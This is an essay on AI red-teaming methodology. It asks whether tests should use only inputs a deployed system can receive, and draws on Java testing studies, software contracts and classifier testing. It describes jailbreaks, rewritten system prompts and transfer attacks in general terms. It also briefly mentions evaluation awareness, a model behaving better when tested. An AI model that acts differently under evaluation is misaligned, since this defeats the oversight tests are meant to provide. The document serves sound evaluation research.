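# Should AI red-teaming use only inputs that a deployed system can receive?

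## What makes a test input reachable, and what a failure then shows

Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find out how it fails. The practice began in American military simulations of the 1960s, in which a "red team" played the adversary. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) traces its spread from there to computer security, airport security and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Red-teaming an AI system is largely a search for inputs that make it misbehave, for example by revealing private data or explaining how to commit a crime. Testers write prompts or generate them by machine, alter images, and plant text in files.

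In unconstrained testing, testers may use any input that the model can process, whether or not it could turn up in practice. With direct access to a language model, they can rewrite the operator's standing instructions, send a message as long as a novel, or invent the first half of a conversation. In interface-bounded testing, they use only what they can supply through the deployment interfaces, the channels through which a system in use receives input. These include chat windows, APIs (interfaces for other programs), uploaded files, web pages that the system reads, and replies from tools.

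Both policies can mislead. Software components often rely on an implicit precondition, an assumption about their inputs that nobody has written down and no code checks. For example, a routine that handles dates may crash on month 13 but never receive it, because users can only pick dates from a calendar. An unconstrained test that supplies month 13 then produces what is known in research on testing Java programs as a false failure, one that cannot occur in use because the test broke the precondition. Interface-bounded testers would not report that crash. But if month 13 can also reach the routine by a route they overlooked, such as a spreadsheet import, the crash can occur in use and they would miss it.

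### Four sets of inputs

A model and the system around it do not accept the same inputs. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a report on research priorities in AI safety, defines a model as a program that processes inputs and generates outputs, and a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters. Four sets make the difference exact:

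- U contains every input that the model can process.
- R contains the reachable inputs, those that some sequence of events at the deployment interfaces can deliver to the model.
- T contains the inputs that testers actually try.
- F contains the inputs that cause failure.

The inputs a deployed system can receive (R) are a subset of all possible inputs (U). Unconstrained testers draw their test inputs (T) from anywhere in U, while interface-bounded testers draw them only from R. The inputs that cause failures (F) may all lie inside R, all lie outside it, or be split between the two. Coverage is the share of important inputs or behaviours that T exercises.

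An input here means everything that shapes one response, not just the latest message. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the response of a system L as L(P; φ), where P is the prompt and φ the configuration. The configuration includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and the temperature (how random the choice of words is). Jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse, can change P or φ. The members of U are therefore pairs of P and φ. A customer who can edit only P can reach only the pairs in which φ has the value the operator set.

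Whether an input belongs to F is less clear-cut, because someone has to judge what counts as a failure. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automatic evaluators to the same responses, which two language models had given under the same attack. The attack success rate, meaning the share of attempted attacks that produce the failure sought, ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. They also reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 did not define harm.

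Whether an input belongs in F also depends on chance, since the same prompt can cause a failure on one try and not on the next. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt with a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a failure will do so at least once in 392 tries with probability 0.98. A claim that an input "causes failure" therefore needs to specify a criterion and a number of tries, because two teams that differ on either are measuring different sets.

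### What a deployment can deliver

R is usually larger than the set of messages users can type, because the system may add other text to the model's input, such as a retrieved document, a stored note from last week's conversation, or an error message from a database. If a timeout cuts an instruction in half, the result is also in R, however unlikely it is, because it comes from a sequence of events at the interfaces. But R may exclude some messages that users can type, because software between the user and the model may block or rewrite them.

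R is a property of a product, not a model. Verma and colleagues rank the points of attack on a language model by how much access each requires. Anyone can use an application's input box. An API adds parameters, including one that an attacker can exploit to uncover the probabilities behind the model's choice of words. External sources such as search indices require more access, and the model's internals and training data require the most, so the likely attackers there are insiders or state agencies. So the same model can have a small R behind a shop's chat window and a much larger one behind an API. If the developer publishes the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), anyone can run the model on any input, and R includes all of U.

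R also changes over time. An operator who raises a length limit, permits attachments or connects the system to a mailbox enlarges R without changing the model, and a false failure may then become a real one. The Singapore AI Safety Institute wants evaluators to record the system version, the environment and the assumptions that link observed behaviour to risk. Without that record, nobody can later work out which R a result applied to.

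Reachability is easy to confuse with validity, realism and frequency. An input is valid if it belongs to the task, as a picture of an animal does for an animal classifier. A customer can paste a page of random letters into a support chat, so that input is reachable but not valid. A sensible complaint that exceeds the chat's length limit is valid, but the system can't receive it. Realism is a judgement about how closely an input resembles what people actually send, and it can change overnight once somebody publishes a working attack. Frequency measures how often an input occurs, and it can be very low even for an input that is reachable, valid and realistic.

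Reachability also doesn't depend on how testers found the input. Search access is what testers may inspect or query while looking for inputs. A team might study a model's internal computations for a week, arrive at an odd sentence, and then type that sentence into the public chat window. The sentence is in R even though no customer has the access the team used to find it. Outside attackers without that access can sometimes use a transfer attack, in which, as Chouldechova and colleagues use the term, they construct the prompt on one model and use it against another. Conversely, a tester who can only type prompts may test inputs outside R without noticing, if the copy under test has a different system prompt from the released one.

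How much search access to grant depends on the threat model, which states who might attack, what they can access and what they want. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, says the threat model determines which tests are "fair game", and compares the choice to a bank hiring people to break into its own vault. The bank might give them lockpicks to test its defences against burglars, or personnel files to test them against a con artist who talks an employee into opening the door. A team with the wrong tools may fail to break in and leave the bank with a false sense of security.

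### Three claims about a system in use

People use red-team results to conclude that a deployed system fails, that it fails at a certain rate, or that it does not fail. Each conclusion needs a different kind of evidence.

The existence claim holds if F and R share at least one member. One failure inside R proves it, provided that the judge was right and the failure recurs when testers repeat it. A failure outside R does not prove it, though it may help testers find one inside R. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) weighs evidence by dividing the probability of the result if the risk is elevated by its probability if the risk is acceptable. Suppose a rewritten system prompt makes nearly every model misbehave, including models with no reachable failure. The ratio is then close to one, so the failure provides almost no evidence about use. Finding no failures does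 not disprove the existence claim, since the testers may have looked in the wrong places.

For the rate claim the best guide is a paper on ordinary software. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, give each input x a probability Q(x) of turning up in operation, and call the whole distribution the operational profile. The probability that a randomly chosen use fails is then

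θ = Σ Q(x), summed over every x in F,

and the probability that N uses in a row all pass is (1 − θ)^N. An unreachable input has Q(x) = 0, so failures outside R add nothing to θ, however many of them testers collect. A failure inside R adds its own Q(x), which may be large or minute. Finding it shows that θ is above zero and very little else.

Keeping T inside R does not fix this. Testers normally choose inputs because they expect trouble, and Frankl and colleagues point out that the failure rate on such inputs need not be related to the rate in operation. To estimate θ, testers have to draw T from Q. Even a clean result is then informative. If one use in a hundred failed, 299 independent tests would all pass less than 5% of the time, and Kaur gives 299 as the sample size for that standard. Clean results are weaker evidence about rare failures. In Kaur's example, 520 clean tests are 0.77 times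 as likely if the failure rate is one in 1,000 as if it is one in 2,000, where a ratio of 1 would mean no evidence at all.

The absence claim, that F and R have no member in common, is the hardest to support. One failure inside R refutes it. A failure outside R does not, but the claim then holds only while the interface keeps that input out, and somebody has to guarantee that. A test that finds no failures cannot establish the claim. Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, state that no testing procedure short of an exhaustive one can prove the absence of faults in a program, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute judges that current tests of AI systems are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful behaviour. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested, is a further difficulty specific to AI.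 If a model behaves better under test, its clean results do not carry over to use. An input that no customer could send might help the model recognise the test.

A proof that no member of U causes failure also covers every member of R, because R lies inside U, even if nobody knows where R ends. Testing a sample from U without finding a failure covers only the members of T, and T may contain almost nothing from R. If a model can read 200,000 characters but the product's input window accepts only 2,000, nearly all the strings in U are too long for the window. A thousand strings drawn at random from U would almost certainly include none that the product could receive.

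Proofs over U also have a drawback. They require more than the deployment needs, so a single unreachable counterexample blocks the proof even if no input in R causes a failure. This drawback is mostly theoretical for frontier AI systems at present, since according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, current methods cannot give strong assurances of this sort about their behaviour.

### An invented example: the support chatbot

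Suppose a shop runs a support chatbot. Customers cannot change the shop's system prompt, and the chat window accepts at most 2,000 characters. A red team gets direct access to the underlying model and runs 1,000 unconstrained tests. Of these, 400 keep the shop's system prompt and stay within the length limit, and the other 600 change the prompt, exceed the limit, or do both. The bot fails 50 times, each time by promising a refund that the shop does not owe. Forty of the failures disappear when the team restores the shop's system prompt. The other ten come from the 400 reachable tests.

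Any one of the ten failures is enough to establish the existence claim. A careful team would still type the inputs into the real chat window, in case an unknown filter stops them. The forty do not support this claim as long as only the shop can edit the system prompt.

The team's test results don't establish the rate claim. Its attack success rate is 50 in 1,000, or 5%, and its rate among reachable tests is 10 in 400, or 2.5%. Neither is an estimate of θ, because the team was trying to provoke refunds, while customers mostly want to know where their parcel is. Suppose the shop searches its records and finds that messages like the ten occur in one conversation in 100,000. With 10,000 conversations a day, these failures would occur about once every ten days, and the chance of a week without one would be roughly a half. θ would then be at least about one in 100,000. Any failures the team never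 found would add to θ, and the shop would need a random sample of real conversations to estimate those.

The ten failures also refute the absence claim. If the shop repairs them and repeats the 400 reachable tests, and all of them pass, the claim is no longer refuted. It is not established either, because 400 messages are a tiny fraction of those that fit in the window. The other forty failures make an implicit precondition explicit, namely that the bot is safe from them only while nobody outside the shop can write its system prompt. If the shop later licenses the bot to partner stores and lets them write their own system prompts, the inputs that caused all forty may move into R at once.

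An interface-bounded team would have run all 1,000 tests inside R. At the same 2.5% failure rate, it would have found 25 reachable failures instead of ten. But the rate might have been lower, because the original team may have learned where to look from some of the failures outside R.

### The case for each policy

The argument for interface-bounded testing starts with how attackers behave. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that attackers take the easiest way in, whether the weakness lies in the AI or in the ordinary software around it. A red team that wants to imitate them has to test the whole system, under an explicit threat model with some basis in reality. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) similarly complain in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that current practice concentrates on flaws in individual models and overlooks how models interact with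 users and environments. Red teams also have limited time, and each hour spent on an unreachable failure is an hour not spent looking for reachable ones. Fixing the unreachable failure may also make the product worse for its users without protecting any of them. Finally, people who read a report full of false failures learn to ignore the next report.

The argument for unconstrained testing starts from the premise that nobody knows R well. Testers need a correct description of R to stay inside it, but they usually get one from the people who built the interface, who will leave out any inputs they overlooked when building it. Attackers can ignore that description, and they have years to search while testers have weeks. The operator will also change the product during those years. Where a harm must not happen even once, missing it is worse than spending some engineering time on a false alarm.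 Even Sinha and colleagues allow speculative threat models, especially for researchers who look for new kinds of attack.

Another reason, from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, is that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model can do, so most evaluations tend to underestimate risk. Some researchers correct for this by testing versions of a model without its refusal safeguards, or with slightly altered internals. But the bound applies to the model, and the worst behaviour found anywhere in U may be worse than anything a particular product allows. An unconstrained test can therefore overstate that product's risk as easily as a narrow test can understate it.

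## Java programs tested through internal methods and through their screens

Ordinary software is well suited to measuring how often unconstrained tests raise false alarms, because a researcher can trace each failure to its cause. Gross, Fraser and Zeller did this in *Exploring Realistic Program Behavior* (2012) for five Java programs: an address book, a pocket calculator, and three office programs called TerpPresent (for presentations), TerpSpreadSheet and TerpWord. The programs range from 409 to 54,394 lines of code. The researchers first used a tool to directly call the programs' methods, which are the named routines inside them. They then used other tools to click and type on the programs' screens as a user would.

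### 181 failures and no defect

They made the direct calls with Randoop, which strings method calls together at random and reports a failure when the result breaks one of a few general rules of correct behaviour. Its tests can come from anywhere in U because it has no information about which calls the finished program would make. Randoop ran for 15 minutes on each program and reported 181 failures. The researchers examined every failure and concluded that no user could trigger any of them.

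The address book accounted for 112 of the 181. One failing test made 88 calls, the last of which raised an exception, Java's signal that something has gone wrong. The researchers cut the test down to a few lines, which do the following:

1. Create an address book, and then a second one.
2. Create a category of contacts in the first address book.
3. Ask the second address book to create a category inside the category that belongs to the first.

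The third step raises the exception because the code implicitly requires a new category and its parent to belong to the same address book. The application has only one address book, so no sequence of clicks can violate this requirement. Gross and colleagues compare the test to building a car with two steering wheels and finding that they conflict. All 112 failures came from mixing address books in this way.

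The researchers called each distinct cause an issue and sorted the issues into three classes. In a JDK issue, the test misuses Java's own library, for example by calling its methods in the wrong order. In a unit issue, the test misuses the program's own code, as with the two address books. An app issue is a defect that some user input would trigger. They found 25 issues, of which 4 were JDK issues, 21 were unit issues and none were app issues. (Their table prints 20 as the total for unit issues, but its rows, 1, 0, 9, 10 and 1, add up to 21, which also fits the overall total of 25.)

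The researchers took 3–4 minutes to find the cause of each failure, so all 181 failures would have taken between 9 and 12 hours, after only 75 minutes of machine time. They point out that a developer would save time by recording each broken assumption so that the tool avoids it in future. At their estimate of 5–10 minutes per issue, recording all 25 issues would take between two and four hours, and someone would still have to rerun the tool. In this case, the developer would have found no defects by doing this work.

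Showing that a failure is false takes more evidence than showing that it is real. One sequence of clicks proves that users can reach a failure, but proving that no user can reach it means ruling out every possible sequence. The researchers judged failures to be false by studying the code, and they were also developing a rival to Randoop. They write that they did their best to find defects in the applications and found none. Readers can easily check the address-book case, but for the 19 unit issues in TerpPresent and TerpSpreadSheet they have to rely on the researchers' judgement or go through the published data.

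### Searching through the screen

The rival tool, EXSYST, tests a program only through its graphical interface. Random clicking would rarely get far into the code, so EXSYST searches with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of test suites and creates new ones from the best. Each test suite is a set of click-and-type sequences.

EXSYST builds the first suites by exploring. It starts the application, looks at which buttons, menus and text fields are available, picks one at random with a preference for actions it has not tried, and repeats. It then scores each suite T by how much of the code the suite exercises:

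fitness(T) = |M| − |M_T| + Σ d(b, T), summed over every branch b.

M is the set of methods in the program, and M_T is the set of methods that T runs. A branch is one of the directions the code can take at a decision point. The distance d(b, T) is 0 if T takes branch b, and otherwise a number up to 1 showing how far T was from taking it. If some code runs only when a field contains 100, a test that enters 90 is closer than one that enters 5. Lower scores are better, so the search can make progress towards a branch before any test takes it.

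Suites with better scores have a higher chance of becoming parents. EXSYST combines two parents by exchanging whole sequences between them, and it inserts, deletes and changes single actions at random. These changes can produce an impossible sequence, such as one that clicks a button in a window that is no longer open. EXSYST therefore keeps a map of the screens it has reached and the actions each one allows. Before it runs a sequence, it deletes any steps that the map shows to be impossible.

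In 15 minutes per program, EXSYST ran an average of 6,373 tests in total, of which 248 failed. These failures came from six errors, all of them real. Gross, Fraser and Zeller, in *EXSYST*, a short paper on the tool, list them:

- In the address book, the "Apply" button stays enabled when no contact is selected, and pressing it raises an exception.
- The calculator displays one thousand as "1,000" but cannot read the comma back in, so entering 500 × 2 + 1 makes it fail.
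- TerpPresent leaves some menu items enabled after the user closes the last document, and choosing one of them raises an exception.
- TerpPresent also loses track of whether a shape is selected if the user inverts the selection twice, deletes the shape and then tries to copy.
- Two further errors occur when a user opens or saves a file without specifying its format or extension.

The longer report also describes a crash in TerpSpreadSheet when a user pastes from an empty clipboard. That crash is not in this list, so the count of six may be one too low.

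GUITAR, an existing tool that also works through the screen, found three errors, all of which EXSYST also found. The comparison slightly favours EXSYST, because GUITAR crashed on TerpPresent, which contained two of the six errors. But GUITAR also needed a preparation phase that usually took longer than 15 minutes, and the researchers did not count that time.

Tests through the screen might miss much of the code, so the researchers measured the share of instructions that each tool ran. They added EvoSuite to the comparison, which uses the same kind of genetic search as EXSYST but calls methods directly. They left out dead classes, parts of the code that nothing else in the application refers to.

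| Program | EXSYST (screen) | GUITAR (screen) | EvoSuite (direct calls) | Randoop (direct calls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address book | 90.7% | 79.6% | 86.7% | 80.7% |
| Calculator | 92.0% | 88.7% | 88.7% | 65.8% |
| TerpPresent | 25.8% | no result | 49.8% | no result |
| TerpSpreadSheet | 39.0% | 28.2% | 33.9% | 13.5% |
| TerpWord | 53.7% | 27.0% | 48.4% | 43.1% |
| Printed average | 60.2% | 55.9% | 61.5% | 50.8% |

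EXSYST had the highest coverage on four of the five programs, although EvoSuite ran about 36 times as many tests. The exception was TerpPresent, where a user must choose a type of object and then mark out an area for it. EXSYST did not manage such combinations. The printed averages are not comparable, because those for Randoop and GUITAR leave out TerpPresent. On the four programs that every tool could test, EXSYST averages about 69% and EvoSuite about 64%. Across all five, EvoSuite is slightly ahead. So restricting the inputs did not reduce coverage much on simple screens, but reduced it by about half on the one program that needed a complicated gesture.

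Some of the coverage that direct calls achieve also does not help predict failures in use, because it comes from dead classes, whose code no user can run. On average, Randoop ran 52.6% of the instructions in these classes and EvoSuite ran 47.3%. EXSYST and GUITAR, which work through the screen, cannot run any of these instructions.

### Whether every failure at the screen is real

Gross and colleagues argue that every system-level failure must be real, not just these six, because a program has to cope with whatever its users do. A developer can dismiss the crash with two address books by pointing out that the application has only one, but can't dismiss the "Apply" button failure that way, because the program left the button enabled.

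The argument works for the existence claim if the tool does only what a user could do. EXSYST operates a virtual screen and acts only on components that are visible, enabled and not blocked by another window. A tool that sent clicks to disabled buttons would produce false failures again. The researchers also give short sequences of actions for the errors EXSYST found, which anyone can repeat by hand.

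A real failure may still be very rare, since few users will, for example, invert an empty selection twice. About 3.9% of EXSYST's tests failed, but that figure can't be used to estimate θ, the failure rate in operation, because EXSYST is designed to favor actions it has not tried before, while people mostly repeat the ones they know.

Finding no failures through the screen is less convincing than finding one. EXSYST notices an error only when the program raises an exception, so a calculator that gave the wrong sum without raising one would pass. The screen may also be only part of R, since a program may read files or receive data over a network. The researchers mention both as routes that later tools could test.

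### When a component gets new callers

*Search-Based System Testing*, the version the researchers published that July, recommends considering this approach wherever a system interface exists. A footnote in the earlier report adds that the approach is suitable only when testers know what the whole program will be. The inputs that can reach a component depend on the code that calls it, and that code can change.

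Suppose a developer reuses the address-book code in a program that merges two people's contacts. Copying a category from one address book to the other is now normal, so the cause of 112 false failures can become a real defect even if the original code is unchanged. A saved copy of Randoop's report would have warned the developer about this, but EXSYST's tests of the old application would not have.

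*Design by Contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997) describes the crash of the European rocket Ariane 5 about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996, at a loss of roughly half a billion dollars. Its engineers had reused a software module from Ariane 4 that converted a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one, which works only for values below 32,768. Engineers had correctly determined that the value could never get that large on Ariane 4's trajectory, so they left the conversion unprotected to save computing time. Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory, the value was too large, and the resulting exception shut down the on-board computers. A test that fed the module a large number would have produced a false failure for Ariane 4, but it would have exposed the fault that later crashed Ariane 5.

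### Real faults among the false ones

Direct calls can also find many real faults, as Fraser and Arcuri (2015) showed on a much larger sample in *1600 Faults in 100 Projects*. They ran EvoSuite on 100 projects drawn at random from SourceForge, a public collection of open-source software. The projects contain 8,844 classes, the units into which Java programmers divide their code. In 6,376 of these classes, EvoSuite triggered at least one exception that the programmer had not declared as a possible outcome.

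Fraser and Arcuri then examined 20 of those classes by hand, chosen at random. Eight (40%) had at least one actual fault. Because the sample was so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 64%, or between 1,217 and 4,074 faulty classes. One class let a caller insert a tree-like structure into itself, after which a routine that visited all its branches kept calling itself until it ran out of memory for further calls. Many of the other exceptions arose because methods had unstated requirements for their inputs. Some methods failed because EvoSuite passed them an empty reference, and others correctly rejected a bad value but had not declared that they might.

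The two studies counted different things, so this result can't be compared directly with zero in 181. Fraser and Arcuri counted classes with at least one fault. EvoSuite found 32,594 distinct combinations of exception and method, about five for each affected class, so the share of individual failures that were real could be well below 40%. Fraser and Arcuri also judged whether the code was defective, without showing that a user of the finished application could trigger the defect. They acknowledge that some failures of this kind cannot occur when the whole program runs, because the rest of the program never passes the input that causes them.

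They regard such failures as critical in a library, which other people's programs will call in ways its developers cannot foresee. In an application, they consider the failures less important, though still a problem for whoever has to modify the code later. By that standard, a developer could reasonably discard everything Randoop found in an address-book application, but not if the same code were a library.

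### Writing the preconditions down

Testers could keep the wide search and still avoid most false failures if they knew what each method expects of its callers. In the programming language Eiffel, programmers can write this into the code as a contract. A clause that begins with the word "require" states the precondition, and the system can check it whenever something calls the method. For the Ariane module, Jézéquel and Meyer give the clause

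require horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias

A testing tool can use such clauses to distinguish invalid tests from defects in the method. If the tool's own call breaks the precondition, the tool discards the test as invalid. If the call satisfies the precondition and the method still fails, the method has a defect. Gross and colleagues say that AutoTest, a random testing tool for Eiffel, avoids false failures for this reason. The address book would need one clause, requiring that a new category's parent belong to the same address book. The clause would also protect the developer of the merging program, because the check would fail at the call that broke the rule.

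One weakness of contracts is that programmers have to write them. Fraser and Arcuri found "assert", Java's simple statement for checking assumptions, in only 38 of their 8,844 classes. A contract can also hide a real failure. If the calculator's programmer had required numbers without commas, a tool that tested that method alone would have discarded the input "1,000" as invalid, even though the calculator's own display produces it. To catch the error, testers would have to examine the calling code too. Neural networks usually have nothing comparable to contracts and tend to process any numbers in the right format.

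Checking also takes computing time, and Jézéquel and Meyer concede that the Ariane engineers would probably have switched the checks off during flight. They value the contract more as documentation. The 16-bit limit appeared in an obscure part of a document but not in the code, and they think a quality-control team would have compared every call against the limit if a contract in the code had stated it. The software engineer Ken Garlington read the article as arguing that Eiffel and contracts were the remedy for the Ariane fault, and criticised it. Jézéquel replied that its aim had been much less ambitious.

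### Reporting only errors that no caller can prevent

A tool can also avoid false failures without contracts or knowledge of the whole program. *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (Le, Raad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes latent errors, which occur only under some conditions set by the caller, from manifest errors, which can occur whatever the caller does. The paper's tool, Pulse-X, looks for memory errors by analysing code without running it, and for most kinds of error it reports only the manifest ones.

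Their example of a latent error is a function that writes the number 10 to whatever memory address it receives. The function crashes if the address is null (points nowhere). Pulse-X records this but does not report it, since the function may rely on its callers never to pass null. If a second function always passes null to this one, the second function has a manifest error, which Pulse-X reports.

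Incorrectness logic, on which the tool rests, is a method for proving that errors are present, where older program logics prove that they are absent. An ordinary proof of an error in a piece of code C shows that C can fail from some starting state. For a manifest error, the requirement is much stricter:

for every starting state s there is an end state s′ such that running C from s can end in the error at s′.

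*Outcome Logic* (2023) reduces this to a single formula whose precondition is "true", so a tool can show that an error is manifest by proving the formula. Because the definition says "can", a manifest error need not occur on every run. Requests for memory sometimes fail, so a function that requests memory without checking whether it got any has a manifest error, even if it works almost every time.

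Le and colleagues prove that a manifest error in a complete program is either reachable from the program's starting point or in dead code. The proof assumes that their formal model matches the real program, and they saw some false alarms involving code the tool could not analyse. With those exceptions, a manifest error is still a real error when the callers change. This suits libraries, where nobody can list the callers and a tool like EXSYST has no screen to work through.

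Le and colleagues tried Pulse-X on OpenSSL, a widely used library for encrypted connections. In an old version, it found 306 issues and reported 26. The OpenSSL developers had since fixed 19 of the 26 and left 3 alone, and the code containing the other 4 no longer existed. Pulse-X reports every memory leak (memory that a program reserves and never releases), on the grounds that leaks are rarely the caller's fault, so the 26 include some latent errors. Le and colleagues count 14 latent leaks among the reports and say developers fixed 7 of them. If both counts describe the same run, developers fixed all 12 of the remaining reports. Pulse-X also found 15 new errors in the current version, which the developers fixed.

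One of the new errors shows that people can misjudge what can reach their own code. A maintainer first rejected the report as a false alarm, thinking that the function that supplied the memory stopped the program whenever a request failed. OpenSSL contained two functions with that name, and the one used here did not stop the program. The maintainer accepted the report after seeing the chain of calls.

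The strict rule can leave real errors unreported. Most of the errors EXSYST found depend on something the user did earlier, such as closing a document or producing a number with a comma in it. An analysis limited to the method that crashes would class these errors as latent, just like the failure with two address books. Telling them apart would require tracing the calls back to the user's actions.

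## Image, malware and network-traffic classifiers tested with infeasible inputs

When Randoop broke an unstated rule in the address book, the program raised an exception, which the researchers could trace back to the rule. A neural network that classifies images raises no such exception, because it returns an answer for any numbers in the right format, such as a 28-by-28 grid of brightness values. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, give the example of an animal classifier that, when shown a picture of a car, names an animal and reports no error. Testers of a classifier therefore have to decide for themselves which inputs are legitimate.

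Researchers testing image classifiers have mostly asked whether people can recognise what a picture shows, while those testing malware and network-traffic classifiers have asked whether any real program or connection could produce the numbers given to the classifier. The main experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used classifiers far smaller than today's AI systems, but researchers still struggled with both questions in papers from 2025 and 2026.

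### Test images that change their meaning

Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the task's labels. They wanted to know how often automatic test generators produce valid images. A generator starts from an image that the classifier labels correctly, alters it until the classifier's answer changes, and reports a failure on the assumption that the correct label has stayed the same.

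Researchers compared five generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels directly. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter values inside a generative network, which then produces a new image. DeepJanus turns a digit into a line drawing, moves the lines and turns the drawing back into pixels. Each generator produced 100 failures on handwritten digits and 100 on photographs of house numbers, always starting from a 5. All except DeepJanus also produced 20 failures on ordinary photographs, starting from a pizza. The researchers then hired 220 people online to label the images, two per image, and discarded any image whose two labelers disagreed about whether it was valid.

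They also ran two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Each one trains a network to compress and rebuild the images that the classifier learned from. The network rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so a large error suggests that an image is invalid. On average, the validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with the human judges on 78%. These averages hide large differences, which are easiest to see on the house numbers:

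| Generator | Valid according to DAIV | Valid according to SelfOracle | Valid according to people | Valid images that still showed a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% |

Both validators accepted every image Sinvad generated, and people judged 90% of them valid. But only 9% of those valid images still showed a 5, so about 8% of the reported failures were mistakes by the classifier. In the rest, the image usually showed a different digit. If Sinvad turned the 5 into a 1 and the classifier answered "1", the test counted a correct answer as a failure. Across the five generators, an average of 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label. Results were better on the other tasks. On handwritten digits, people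 judged all of DLFuzz's images valid, and 99% of them kept their label.

These failures are false for a different reason from the ones in the Java study. A house number that now shows a 1 may well be reachable, since a camera could photograph one like it. But the expected answer is wrong, which puts the input in F when it does not belong there. Restricting the tests to R would not remove this error.

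An animal classifier that accepts uploads from users will receive pictures of other things, such as cars. Whether labelling a car "dog" counts as a failure depends on what the operator has promised. Which images a classifier can receive also depends on who supplies them. Riccio and Tonella regard direct changes to pixels as more relevant to security testing than to ordinary testing, because a working camera would rarely produce them. Attackers can set every pixel if they upload a file, but not if they have to go through a camera.

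Human checks have since become common in this field. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, lists input validity among seven aspects on which researchers evaluate test generators. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors accepted 11 of 25 failure-causing images of handwritten digits (44%) when the generator was unrestricted, and 80% when the researchers kept it closer to typical images. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) separates three judgements: whether an image keeps its label, how realistic it looks, and whether people can tell at all.

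*XMutant* (2025) also covers text, using ChatGPT to label each altered film review as positive, negative or meaningless. The researchers ran it five times per review and averaged the results. Using an AI judge saves labour, but averaging reduces only random errors, so it won't help if ChatGPT consistently misreads a certain kind of sentence.

### Invalid images and coverage

The validity of test inputs also affects how testers measure progress. A common measure for neural networks is neuron coverage, the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. Test generators such as DeepXplore try to raise this share, on the theory that a more thoroughly tested network is less likely to behave unexpectedly.

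Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, showed that invalid images can inflate measures of test coverage, such as the share of a network's units that the tests activate. Ordinary programs usually check their inputs in one place and process them in another, so an invalid input exercises only the checks and the error handling. A neural network processes valid and invalid images with the same units. In a digit classifier with 52 units, the first 100 valid images from DeepXplore activated 36 units, a coverage of 69.2%. Adding the first 100 invalid images raised the count to 42 units, or 80.8%. In comparisons across eight networks, three generators and four coverage measures, the invalid tests covered at least as much as the valid ones in 72% of cases.

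A generator can increase coverage without keeping its images valid, and invalid images may increase it further. Gross and colleagues could correct for a similar effect in Java by excluding dead classes from the count, but a neural network has no separate part to exclude.

Dola and colleagues classed 42% of the generated tests as invalid on average, including every test from a generator called DeepConcolic. To reduce the number, they changed what DeepXplore tries to maximise:

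new objective = old objective + λ × resemblance to the training images

The weight λ controls how much resemblance counts. The altered tool produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many for house numbers. It also cut the average time per valid test from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes.

The weakness in Dola and colleagues' study is that they judged validity with their own automatic validator, DAIV, and asked no human judges. Riccio and Tonella later compared DAIV with people on 93 of DeepXplore's handwritten digits. DAIV rejected 65 images that people could read, accepted all 18 that people could not, and was right about only the other 10 (11%). It did much better on some other generators, and was right about 98% of Sinvad's digits. Still, the 42% figure may be much too high. It is safer to read the coverage finding as being about images unlike the training data than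 about images nobody can recognise.

### Feature vectors that match no program

Before a malware detector classifies a program, software converts the program into a feature vector, a list of numbers that might record which permissions it requests, which functions it imports and how many it imports in total. The classifier receives only this list. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues call the set of actual programs the problem space and the set of vectors the feature space. A feature mapping φ turns each program z into its vector x = φ(z).

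The quickest way to test such a classifier is to edit the vector directly, without changing the program. The tester looks for a change δ to the vector x that makes the classifier label x + δ as harmless. Suppose a malicious program imports ten functions. Its vector has ten entries set to 1 and another entry that gives the total as ten. The tester finds that setting two more entries to 1 fools the classifier, and leaves the total unchanged. No program can match the edited vector, because it lists twelve imported functions but gives their total as ten. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from phishing detection, where an edited vector describes a web page on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites.

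For the classifier alone, U contains every vector of the right length. R contains only the vectors that φ can compute from a real file, because a deployed detector receives files and computes the vectors itself. (Similarly, no typed text produces certain sequences of tokens, the units of text that language models process.) For images, U and R are nearly the same, because anyone who can edit an image file can set each pixel to any permitted value.

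Even when some program does match the edited vector, nobody may know how to write it. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. Adding a function call to a program means adding its parameters and the code that it depends on, and these alter other features. The tester aims for x + δ and gets

φ(z′) = x + δ + η,

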